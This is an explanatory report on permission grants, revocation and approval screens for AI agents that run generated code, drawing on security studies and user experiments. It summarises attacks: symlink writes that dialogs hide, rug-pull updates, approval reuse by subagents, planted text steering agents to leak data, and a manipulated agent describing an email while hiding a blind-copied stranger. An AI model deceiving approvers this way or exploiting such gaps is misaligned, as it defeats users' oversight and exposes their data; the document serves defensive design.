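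The check also makes tasks harder for the model to complete. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 14 percentage points. In the retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's code. Models trained on more Scala might do better, but for now a host would give up some reliability to get the earlier check.

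### Turning the declaration into a grant

Most generated applications will use ordinary languages and libraries, so the host has to build a boundary around them from the declaration. It should first compare the declaration with a ceiling, the most that the user or an organisation allows for this kind of application. If the agent requests access to the whole home folder for an application that totals receipts, the host can refuse without asking the user.

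Some combinations of permissions need attention even if each permission is acceptable on its own. Pandey and colleagues found 628 skills that had access to private data, handled material from strangers and could send data out. Suresh and Gao's system can forbid an agent from holding two such permissions at once. The expense application combines all three, because it reads private receipts, which come from many businesses, and contacts a server for exchange rates. A strict ban on such combinations would block the application unless the host downloaded the rates beforehand.

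Once the declaration passes these checks and the user has approved whatever needs approval, the host translates it:

| Part of the declaration | What the host does |
|---|---|
| Read `Receipts/` | Adds a Landlock rule that allows reading in that folder |
| Connect to `rates.example.com:443` | Puts that name and port on the proxy's allowlist |
| Write to `scratch/` | Adds a Landlock rule that allows creating, changing and renaming files there |
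| Duration of one run | Stops all the application's processes at the end and removes the proxy entry |
| Purpose | Shows it to the user but creates no rule |
| An entry the host doesn't recognise | Rejects the declaration and tells the agent why |

The last row matters most in formats that can deny access as well as allow it. If a host skips an unknown entry that denies access, a folder that someone meant to protect stays open, whereas skipping an unknown entry that allows access only leaves the application without that access.

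This translation produces the grant, which can be narrower than the declaration. The host should record exactly what it enforced, because the declaration shows only what the agent requested.

### When the agent rewrites the code

An approval for one version of a program shouldn't automatically cover the next. Bühler and colleagues describe an attack called a rug pull, in which someone publishes a harmless MCP server, waits until people trust it and then releases a malicious update. Generated applications change much more often than MCP servers, since the agent may rewrite the code after every error message.

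A host can tie the grant to a version with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if one character of the input changes. The hash should cover the application's code, the declaration and the installed files of every library. Recording only the libraries' names is not enough. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 99% of the 2,871 skills that declare a dependency on other software leave at least one version open, so the same name can refer to different code a week later. Before each run, the host recalculates the hash and refuses to use the old grant if the hash has changed.

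When the app's hash changes, the host can compare the new declaration with the existing grant, so that the user isn't prompted for every corrected typo. If the new version needs the same access or less, the host can issue a new grant for it within the same task without asking. If it needs more, the host stops and asks about the addition. For example, when the user wants the spreadsheet emailed to an accountant, the agent adds an entry for sending email, and the host asks about that entry alone.

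This rule limits access but not behavior. A rewritten expense application with the same declaration could calculate different totals or include receipt details in its requests for exchange rates. The host might therefore require a new test run for each version of an application that handles sensitive data, even when the permissions haven't changed.

### Expiry and revocation

A permission that remains after its task ends becomes a kind of ambient authority, because whatever code runs next can use it. The simplest remedy is a time limit. For example, Android lets users allow access to the camera, microphone or location for a single use, and it withdraws permissions from apps that nobody has opened for months.

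AgentCap, Suresh and Gao's system, issues much shorter grants for individual tool calls. Their sample policy for a banking agent contains this entry, shown here in part:

```
grant send_money {
  action: write
  resource: "bank_account/transfers"
  intent: [pay_bill, send_payment]
  requires: [get_balance]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

The agent must state one of the two permitted purposes and already hold permission to check the balance. If the request passes, AgentCap issues a signed token that is valid for one call within 30 seconds. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the bank. The last line makes AgentCap reject a recipient's account number that appears only in untrusted material, such as a document the agent has read, and accept one that also appears in the user's request.

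The stated purpose is the weakest part, because the model supplies it and it can be false. The limits on calls and recipients are more useful. For example, a limit of one message to the accountant's address would prevent restarts from sending duplicate emails, although the host would have to issue another grant if the first attempt failed.

On AgentDojo's 949 attack cases, AgentCap reduced the share of successful attacks from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the agents' task completion rates also fell, by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. Suresh and Gao ran each test once and wrote the policies themselves, knowing the benchmark's tools and task descriptions. A host builder who can't foresee the tasks would probably write worse policies. AgentCap controls only calls that pass through its gateway, so it could limit the email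 but not the files that the expense application opens directly.

A time limit on access can expire before a slow task finishes or outlast a fast one. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a system, Portico, that instead ends access when the subtask that justified it is complete. In the paper's main example, a coding agent begins with access to one source file and its test, then requests a second file, which the task's rules allow if needed. Portico gives the agent a temporary handle for that file, cancels it when the tests pass, and rejects any later attempt to use it.

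Portico determines whether a subtask is finished or still in progress from events that the agent can't forge, such as the result of a test that Portico started itself, rather than from the agent's own claim. The host could treat the expense application the same way, ending its access after checking the finished spreadsheet instead of waiting for the application to report success.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that gave the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both completed all ten test runs. Afterwards, the version without revocation let the agent reuse the old access in all ten, and Portico let it do so in none. This confirms that revocation works but doesn't show how often agents would misuse leftover access, because the tests prompted the reuse.

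Early expiry can also interrupt legitimate work. In a larger set of coding tasks, agents completed 87% with Portico and 97% with a fixed list of permissions. On real software projects, Portico completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some rules ended access too early, and some agents didn't ask for it again.

How a host withdraws access depends on the boundary. A proxy can remove a server from its allowlist and close the open connection. File access is harder to withdraw because Landlock doesn't check reads from a file that the application has already opened. The host also can't tighten the rules of a running process from outside. The reliable method is to end the process and start another with fewer permissions.

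Ending access also doesn't erase what the application has already read. If the host ends access to the Receipts folder while the network is still open, the application can send the amounts it holds in memory. Downloading the exchange rates before the run avoids this, because the application then never has access to the receipts and the network at the same time.

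## What an approval screen must show, and how it can mislead

When a declaration passes the host's own checks, some of the access may still need the user's approval. The screen has to describe that access in a few lines. The user can compare those lines with the original request but usually not with the code, and so won't notice if the code can do something else. The table gives an example, for the expense application, of each of the seven kinds of mismatch found in current products or in tests of them.

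| Mismatch | What the user sees | What the code can do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file name resolves elsewhere | "Save `expenses.xlsx`?" | Overwrite a different file, because `expenses.xlsx` is a link to it | Show the file that the write would reach |
| The action comes before the buttons | "Accept this change?" | Nothing more, because the change has already happened | Hold the action until the user answers |
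| A command starts other programs | "Install the PDF library?" | Run scripts that the library's authors wrote | Show and enforce limits for the whole installation |
| Another session or agent reuses the approval | "Allow reading Receipts?" | Read the folder next week for a different task | Tie the approval to one agent, one run and an end time |
| The agent writes the description | "Emails the totals to your accountant" | Send a copy to somebody else as well | Generate the text from the actual request |
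| Steps are harmless singly but not together | "Send `expenses.xlsx` to your accountant?" | Send every receipt, although the user wanted to share only the total | Show the user's instruction and what the file contains |
| Nothing enforces a stated limit | "Connects only to `rates.example.com`" | Connect to any server | Show only limits that the host enforces |

### File names that lead elsewhere

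A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to another file, and a program that writes to the link in the usual way changes that other file. *GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, tells how six AI coding assistants worked on a project containing a link that looked like one of the project's settings files but pointed to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. All six assistants wrote through the link to the sensitive file.

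| Assistant | What the user saw before the write | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | The link's name | Fixed |
| Claude Code | The link's name | Rejected the report; current versions show a warning |
| Amazon Q Developer | Nothing; an Undo button came afterwards | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Windsurf | Nothing; Accept and Reject buttons came afterwards | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
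| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |

In Claude Code's case, the model's reasoning had already identified the file as a link to Claude's own settings. The user needed this information, but the code that built the dialog didn't use it, so the dialog described the action only as an edit to `project_settings.json`.

Anthropic replied that the case was outside its threat model, the set of attacks the product is supposed to resist. The user has to confirm that they trust the folder before a session starts, and in this case had also approved the edit. Wiz answers that consent requires accurate information, so a person who approves a change to one file has not agreed to a change to another.

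The first half of Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a malicious project can do harm in many ways once somebody trusts it, for example through its build scripts. The second half is weaker. The edit dialog exists because trusting a folder doesn't mean approving every later action, and the user could only judge what the dialog showed. Whoever is to blame, the host can look up the real destination with almost no effort.

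Anthropic and Wiz also disagree about when the warning about links was added. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that it had added the warning after an internal review and shipped it in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before it received the report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and mentions the warning only for versions from 2.1.173 onwards. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* dates the warning to around the time of publication. An early warning that didn't cover the tested case would explain the difference, though neither company offers that explanation.

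Google owns Wiz and makes Antigravity, one of the six products, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*. Comparisons between vendors therefore call for some caution, although the report also rates Antigravity's flaw as critical. The general finding has independent support. The Hacker News reports that in May another company, Adversa AI, described the same pattern in six coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor. It found no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

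To keep the screen from misleading the user, the host follows every link before it displays a path, and warns the user if the destination is outside the project. The path must still lead to the same place when the write happens. In the expense application's case, the host itself saves the spreadsheet by renaming a finished file to the destination path. On Linux and macOS, renaming replaces a link at the destination instead of writing through it. A link higher up in the path could still redirect the file, so the host should open the destination folder before it shows the screen, as Zed does, and rename the file into that open folder.

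### Buttons that appear after the action

Windsurf had already written the new content to disk when it showed its Accept and Reject buttons, although they appeared to let the user decide whether to change the file. Wiz describes the dialog as an undo mechanism rather than a gate. Amazon Q Developer labelled its button more accurately, as "Undo". Augment showed no dialog for writing or reading, and in one test it printed a credential from outside the project in the chat.

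Undoing a change is often enough for a paragraph in a draft, but the file changed in these tests determined who could log in to the computer. An attacker could have used the new access before the user had read the dialog. Clicking Reject restores the file but doesn't end a session that someone has already opened. The same problem affects any file that another program may read before the user clicks Reject.

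A host can show the user a finished result without this risk. The expense application writes its spreadsheet in the scratch folder, the host shows a preview, and the file reaches the user's documents only after the user approves it. But the host has to ask about connections to the exchange-rate server before it starts the application, because the application needs the rates to produce the spreadsheet.

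If a product does make changes first, the button should be called "Undo". "Reject" implies that nothing has happened yet.

### Commands that start other programs

An approval screen can show the exact command and still leave out most of its effects. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared agents' approval records with what then ran. They sorted effects into six classes: starting processes, changing files, changing a session's environment settings, using the network, using containers, and using tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A record is incomplete if it omits any class of effect that the execution had.

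In one case, an agent asked to install the packages for Vite, a tool for building websites. The record included the exact `pnpm install` command, so it was clear that a process would start. After approval, the package manager wrote files to the project folder and ran the project's post-installation script, which called a tool that sets up Git hooks. Nothing malicious happened, but the record did not include any file changes.

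Zhang and colleagues then examined how much a host could have worked out before the approval. A host can predict that `pnpm install` changes files from general knowledge of the command, but other effects depend on the project. Two agents requested approval to call a named documentation tool, and only a 123-byte configuration file showed that the tool ran on a remote server and so used the network.

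| Information available before approval | Incomplete records among all 111 pairs | Incomplete records among 11 runs on public projects |
|---|---|---|
| The approval record | 40 | 10 |
| The record and general knowledge about the command | 17 | 2 |
| The record, that knowledge and the project's files | 13 | 0 |

The first figure, 40 of 111, doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. Sixty of the pairs came from small projects built to trigger such effects, and 30 of those records were incomplete. Another 40 came from a check that the recording method didn't itself create gaps, and none appeared. The 11 runs on public projects are more realistic, but the researchers had selected cases whose configuration files contained mechanisms for starting further steps. The classes are also broad, so a record that includes "changes files" counts as complete whether the program writes to its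 own package folder or to the user's tax returns.

Careful reading cannot make up for missing information. Suppose two installations produce identical screens, and the user would want to approve one and refuse the other. A user who has only the screen approves both with the same probability, *p*. The chance of a correct decision is *p* for the first installation and 1 − *p* for the second, and

*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

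A user who is always right about one is therefore always wrong about the other. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for any decision rule that uses only the approval record.

The researchers also tested whether a program could predict the missing effects in advance. The program read files such as package lists, build instructions and the scripts they refer to, and the researchers finalized its predictions before running anything. Of 18 planned workflows from 18 new projects, 17 ran. On average, the predictions included 92.6% of the effects that occurred (recall), and 94.1% of the predicted effects occurred (precision). Predictions from the command alone had the same precision but a recall of 77.0%. Adding the full predictions to the approval records reduced the number of omitted effects from 10 to 3.

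The improvement came with many more approval requests, because the test policy added one in 17 of the 18 cases. Nine of the 17 workflows that ran had no effects beyond those already disclosed in the command-only record. A host could avoid most of the extra requests by showing the predictions on the approval screen it already displays. Zhang and colleagues suggest separate fields for the command and its predicted effects, with each effect linked to the file that revealed it.

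For the expense application, the limits of the installation sandbox are more reliable than a prediction. They apply to every script that the installation starts, so the host can show them on the screen even if it cannot determine what the scripts do. A prediction is still useful for spotting an unusual package, such as a PDF library that is about to set up Git hooks.

### Approvals that another session or agent reuses

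*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) studies whether the action that runs is the one somebody approved, a related problem with almost the same name. The paper distinguishes six types of failure and tests them on Claude Code, with 19 or 20 valid runs per test. The table lists seven tests because one type of failure had two tests.

| Failure type | What the test checked | Runs in which it happened |
|---|---|---|
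| Scope | An approved test command starts a program that reads a file the approval doesn't mention | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | An approved commit includes an extra file because of a hook | 9 of 20 |
| Temporal | A new session uses a rule that stands for an earlier session's approval | 20 of 20 |
| Tool, different tool | The agent uses the shell to reach a server, with permission only for fetching another website | 0 of 19 |
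| Tool, same name | An approved command name leads to a different program | 20 of 20 |
| Delegation | A subagent, a helper that the main agent starts, uses the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 |
| Semantic | The agent's description of a command omits the file it touches | 2 of 20 |

The study is a working draft on a single product. Wang planted the hook, the substitute program and the other traps, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users would encounter them. Nobody clicked an approval button, because the permissions were already in the settings file. The runs weren't fully independent, since each began with a summary of an earlier session.

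The 45% result for commits measures how often the agent chose the approved wording. The settings approved one exact command, `git commit -m "wip"`. A hook in the project added every changed file that Git was tracking to each commit, including a notes file that the user had not meant to include. In nine of the 20 runs, the agent used the approved command, and the notes file was committed every time. In ten others, the agent tried a different commit command, usually one that named only the file it had worked on. Claude Code refused these commands because their text didn't match, even though they were safer than the approved one. In the remaining run, the agent didn't try to commit.

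The temporal and delegation results depend on how an approval is defined. Wang defines it as covering only the agent and session present when the user gave it, unless the configuration explicitly extends it. A user who clicks "Always allow" may well expect the permission to last into the next session, and in that case the product worked as labeled. The temporal test used a made-up identifier to represent the earlier session, and didn't carry an approval from one real session into another. Together, the tests still show that Claude Code doesn't check whether the session or agent has changed since the approval. For narrower approvals, the host has to add these checks itself and show the user the scope being offered.

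#### What an approval token can check

Wang proposes fixing this with an approval token. When somebody approves an action, a program outside the agent records the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope and an expiry time. It combines these with a secret key into a code that nobody can produce without the key. Before each later call, the program recomputes the code from that call's details and refuses the call if no valid token matches.

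| Failure type | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 94.7% | 0% |
| Temporal | 100% | 0% |
| Argument | 45% | 40% |
| Scope | 100% | 100% |
| Semantic | 10% | 10% |
| Tool, different tool | 0% | 0% |

Wang calculated these results by replaying recorded calls through the checker, then confirmed the first two in six live runs. The token stops a subagent because the subagent's identifier differs from the one in the token. It doesn't stop the hook, because the agent, the session and the command are all as approved. The five-point improvement for commits comes from one run, in which the agent had attached a second command to the approved one. The replay didn't include the substitute program, but the token should fail to stop it for the same reason it fails to stop the hook.

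The six live runs also ended without completing the task. In the delegation test, for example, the user had asked the main agent to pass the job on, so the token blocked work that the user wanted. Wang did not test whether the system could allow a legitimate subagent and still refuse an unauthorised one. The prototype stored its key in a file that the agent's user account could read, so an agent could have used the key to make its own tokens.

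Once a token has been used, it must also stay used. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, examined ten software packages for building and connecting agents. Five of them kept the record of a used approval in the run's saved state, so when the researchers restored an earlier state and resumed, the approved action ran again. Rolling back the expense application after a crash could likewise restore a used permission to send email, so the host should keep its list of used approvals outside the saved state.

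In a test of eight approval mechanisms, four allowed someone to change the action between approval and execution. It is safest for the host to store the action the user saw and execute that copy. If the agent resends the request with different details, the host treats it as a new request.

### Descriptions that the agent writes

Many approval screens include a sentence written by the agent. Zed, for example, requires its agent to give a reason whenever it asks for more access, shows the reason in the prompt, and advises users to consider whether it makes sense. The reason can help a user recognise an unnecessary request, but someone who has manipulated the agent may also have influenced the reason it gives.

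Kodathala and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The manipulated agent also blind-copies a stranger but describes the action only as sending the report to the boss, which is true but incomplete. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the action when they saw only that description, and all refused when they saw a card that listed both recipients.

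That card is an example of trusted rendering. A program outside the agent's control builds the text from the call that will run, so the agent can't leave anything out. Kodathala and colleagues also designed the card to resist attempts to hide things inside the values themselves:

- The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path.
- Values appear in quotation marks with their types, so that two different actions never produce the same card.
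- Invisible characters become visible, and the card shortens very long values and marks them.
- Names that the agent chose appear in a separate section, so that they can't imitate the card's own labels.
- A warning marks any command that contains program code.
- The agent's explanation stays folded away under a label stating that nobody has verified it.

Across 23 harmful requests, the models refused 30% when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card and none when they saw the description. Most of the refusals of harmless requests happened because the test cards contained placeholder text instead of real messages. Without those cases, the rate would have been 2%.

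The experiments involved no people. One simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, and attacks on it succeeded 54% of the time whether it saw the card or the agent's description. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. The language models acting as approvers decided almost identically with and without the explanation. Nobody knows yet whether people behave more like the simulated approver or the language models, so a cautious host would keep the explanation collapsed or leave it out.

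The host should build the approval screen for a generated application from the grant, which lists the files and servers that the sandbox will let the program reach. If the host instead built the screen from the command that starts the expense application, `python expenses.py`, it would show the program's name but nothing about receipts or servers.

### Steps that are harmless singly but not together

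Suppose the user wants the accountant to see the total but not the individual receipts. The application writes a spreadsheet with one row per receipt, as it has done before. Later the agent asks to send `expenses.xlsx` to the accountant. The file name, recipient and description are all correct, and the user has approved emails to the accountant, but the file contains the receipts the user wanted to withhold.

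Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a cumulative authorization failure, in which individually permitted steps add up to a forbidden result. In their example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor "summary totals only", but text planted in a supplier's note leads it to copy complete invoice rows into the report. Checking each step separately doesn't reveal the problem. A complete log contains the evidence, but the reader has to find and connect the two or three relevant entries.

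The Cumulative Consent Ledger, an alternative approval screen, quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. It then describes the combined result in one statement: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and the next step would send it to the auditor. Each part of the statement links to the recorded events behind it, and the screen marks any missing evidence. It leaves the user to judge whether the action is a violation.

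The researchers compared four screens by testing each on a separate group of 20 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instruction.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
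| With the user's instruction and a complete log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last two screens contained the same facts and differed only in arrangement. After statistical adjustment, approvals of harmful requests were 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have had no effect. Most of the drop in approvals, from 55.0% to 32.5%, came when the screens gained information. Even with the ledger, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the ledger was no better than the log, with 7 approvals out of 30 for each.

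#### Tracing where a file came from

To produce its statement, the ledger needs to know where each file came from. A monitor records every operation and assumes that a new file may contain something from each file that went into it. If *L*(*f*) is the set of sources of file *f*, then a file written from inputs *a* and *b* has

*L*(new file) ⊇ *L*(*a*) ∪ *L*(*b*).

In a separate test without people, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases. When it blocked suspicious or unclear actions automatically, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52. This agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104.

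Those results assume that the monitor has a record of every operation. When records were incomplete, it detected only 63.8% of the cumulative violations, down from 86.2%. A generated application leaves a gap in the records because the host can record it opening 40 receipts and writing one spreadsheet but can't follow the data in between. Under the rule above, the spreadsheet counts as derived from all 40 receipts, whether it contains 40 rows or a single total. The host can distinguish these cases only by inspecting the finished file, and its approval screen should report what the file contains.

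### Limits that nothing enforces

The expense application's screen might state that the program connects only to `rates.example.com`, because its declaration contains that entry. If the host never set up the proxy, or if the application can bypass it, the statement only describes what the agent intended. The `allowed-tools` field in skills can mislead in a similar way, because it appears to limit which tools a skill can use but only removes permission prompts.

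A limit that normally works can also be missing on a particular run. When Zed runs a command without its sandbox on Linux, it puts the warning in the command's output, so the user learns about the missing protection only after the command has run. Zed handles network access on Windows better. Its sandbox there can allow all network access or none, but cannot restrict a command to one server. If the agent requests access to a single server, Zed rejects the request and the agent has to request unrestricted access instead, which makes the prompt more alarming but accurate.

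A host can apply the same principle to every line of its screen by setting up the boundary, checking that the rules are active, and only then displaying them as limits. If a rule fails to load, the host shouldn't offer a button to run the application.

A statement of purpose, such as "uses your receipts only to calculate totals", belongs with the agent's explanation, not in the list of limits, because no sandbox boundary can enforce it.

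### Rewriting the expense application's screen

A host might show this screen before it starts the program:

```
Expense Assistant wants to run

Securely totals your receipts.
Only reads your Receipts folder.

Command: python expenses.py

[ Allow ]    [ Always allow ]    [ Cancel ]
```

The agent wrote the two sentences in the middle. "Only" suggests a limit, but the user can't tell whether one exists. The screen also doesn't show the exchange-rate server or where the spreadsheet will go. The command is accurate, but most people would learn nothing from it. Nor can the user tell whether "Always allow" covers later versions of the program, other agents or other folders.

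With the boundary in place, the host can generate this version from the grant:

```
Run the expense application once?

You asked: "Add up the receipts in my Receipts
folder in one currency."

This program will be able to:

  READ      every file in /home/user/Receipts
            (40 files at the moment)
  CONNECT   to rates.example.com, port 443
            It could send receipt details there.
  WRITE     to a private temporary folder

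It cannot open your other documents or contact
other servers. Any program it starts has the
same limits.

When it finishes, you can preview the result
before it is saved as a new file:
  /home/user/Documents/expenses.xlsx

This permission is for this version of the program.
It ends with the run, after 10 minutes at most.

> Agent's explanation (not verified)
> Technical details

[ Run once ]    [ Don't run ]
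```

The user's request comes first so that the user can compare it with the access listed below. For example, microphone access would look out of place under a request to add up receipts. The screen shows the full path after the host has followed any links in it. It also includes a warning that receipt details could go to the exchange-rate server, because the proxy can't prevent this. If the host downloads the rates beforehand, the screen no longer needs the two lines about the server.

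The new screen has no "Always allow" button. Someone who totals receipts every month might reasonably want one, and the host could instead offer "Allow this version to read this folder on the first of each month", with an end date. The technical details contain the command, the fingerprint of the code and the declaration, and the list of installed libraries. Most users will never open them, but an administrator may need them after something goes wrong.

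The screen is longer than the first one and takes more time to read. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the more informative screens took about twice as long to read as the short description. The host can save users' time for decisions that matter by not asking them whether to install the PDF library, provided that the library comes from an approved package server and installs in a sandbox without personal files.

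If the user later asks the agent to send the total to the accountant, the host needs a separate screen:

```
Send expenses.xlsx to accountant@example.com?

You asked: "Send my accountant only the total."

This file contains 40 rows, one for each receipt,
with shop names, dates and amounts, and one total.

You cannot take the email back after sending it.

[ Send this file ]    [ Don't send ]
```

The host counts the rows itself instead of asking the agent, and it opens the file in a sandbox in case the contents are malicious. It also copies the file before showing the approval screen and attaches that copy to the email, so the application can't swap in a different spreadsheet while the user is reading.

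## How people and automated reviewers decide

An accurate permission screen can still fail if the user doesn't read it, misunderstands it or agrees out of habit. With the best screen Hossain and colleagues tested, volunteers still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, even though judging requests was their only task. A user who just wants their receipts totaled has less reason to read carefully.

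### Attention and comprehension

The best-known evidence comes from phone apps. In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online, and observed and interviewed 25 in a laboratory. In each study, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allow.

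Clearer wording can help people understand a permission request, but it can't help the five out of six who never look at it. Android now asks for its most sensitive permissions while the app is running, so these percentages don't describe today's phones, let alone agents. Getting people to notice a request and helping them understand it still need separate solutions.

*Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (Wen, 2026) draws on this work to examine the descriptions of 878 cybersecurity skills. A text search found that 92% of the descriptions named the inputs, tools or other things the skill relies on, 63% named an output and 51% mentioned limits. Only 19% gave an example, and 2.3% had all four. The study did not test what readers understood, so the benefit of examples remains a plausible guess. Still, a host could easily add examples. The expense application's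 screen could show a sample spreadsheet row from the test run with made-up receipts.

### What developers report about their approvals

Many developers who say they review an agent's code carefully also say they approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 64 (61%) said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 65 of 97 (67%) said they often did so, a difference that could easily be chance.

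The 61% figure is for at least one of the seven types of action in the survey. For any single type, the share of all respondents was lower, ranging from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected services. Even so, an action can do harm without leaving any trace in the code. A developer might check every line of the expense application and still approve the installation of its PDF library without checking it.

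In the survey, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to report more approvals without close review, but they didn't report using more safeguards. This doesn't support the idea that developers skip the prompts because they have other protections. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both what they had heard about and how closely they reviewed actions.

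Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. The survey can't show that the diffs caused this, but the result fits the idea that people check more when they have something concrete to check.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said there is no point in using an agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

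People in this study also described sensible rules of thumb. Of the survey respondents, 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access. The last rule would mislead the expense application's user, because the main danger is that the application reads private documents and sends them somewhere.

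All these numbers are self-reports from people who chose to take part and who may describe themselves as more careful than they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did. In the interviews, which allowed follow-up questions, almost half the participants described partial understanding or none.

### What people did in practice and in an experiment

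Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic figures that Salerno and colleagues cite. This rate alone doesn't show whether users review requests carefully, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% if that share of requests deserved approval. To judge that, we would also need to know what share of bad requests users approved.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some people apparently stop checking each request and watch the agent work instead. Watching is harder with a generated application, which may finish running before the user notices anything wrong.

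Researchers can decide before an experiment which requests go beyond the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions the agent attempted. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

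One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model first reviewed each action and either allowed it or passed it to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
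|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s, including writing the rules |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so the rules rarely settled whether an action could run. When prompted, they approved most of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, people approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

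Selection could explain part of this difference, since anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, but it can't explain all of it. For the lounge pass, 19 of the 31 rule-writers who saw the prompt approved it. Even if the other four had seen the prompt and refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% in the group that was asked about every action.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but a participant could reasonably welcome some of those actions. In the first group, for example, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that action, the approval rates in the last row of the table become 32%, 40% and 61%.

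The simulation also involved no real money or messages and lasted about 11 minutes. Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, the group with rules still blocked significantly less than the group that approved every action, but its difference from automated review was no longer statistically significant.

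Participants felt in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least. A host builder therefore can't use satisfaction ratings to judge whether an approval system protects people.

### Why fewer prompts do not show better decisions

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many approval requests. Anthropic cites it as a reason for Claude Code's sandbox, which lets commands run without approval as long as they stay inside the sandbox's limits. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe how the company measured the reduction or what users decided about the remaining prompts.

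A made-up example shows what is missing. Suppose a week's work produces 100 prompts, five of which the user should refuse, and the user approves 93% of everything without reading it. On average,

5 × 0.93 = 4.65

bad requests get through. A sandbox then removes 84 of the prompts. If all five bad requests are among the remaining 16 and the user keeps the same habit, 4.65 still get through. The user saves a lot of time and is no safer.

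Safety improves if the boundary blocks harmful effects without asking, which depends on its rules, or if the user reads the remaining prompts more carefully. More careful reading is plausible, but Yan's experiment doesn't support it. People in the group with automated review saw 10 prompts instead of 18, and seven of the 10 concerned unrequested actions, but they blocked slightly fewer of those actions than the people who answered every prompt. The short session may not have caused much fatigue, so somebody who answers prompts all day might benefit more from seeing fewer of them.

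### When to ask

A host can also change when it asks. Suppose the expense application reads 40 receipts, connects to one server and saves one spreadsheet.

| When the host asks | Questions in a normal run | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | 42 | The user sees every file and connection | Forty nearly identical questions teach the user to click without reading |
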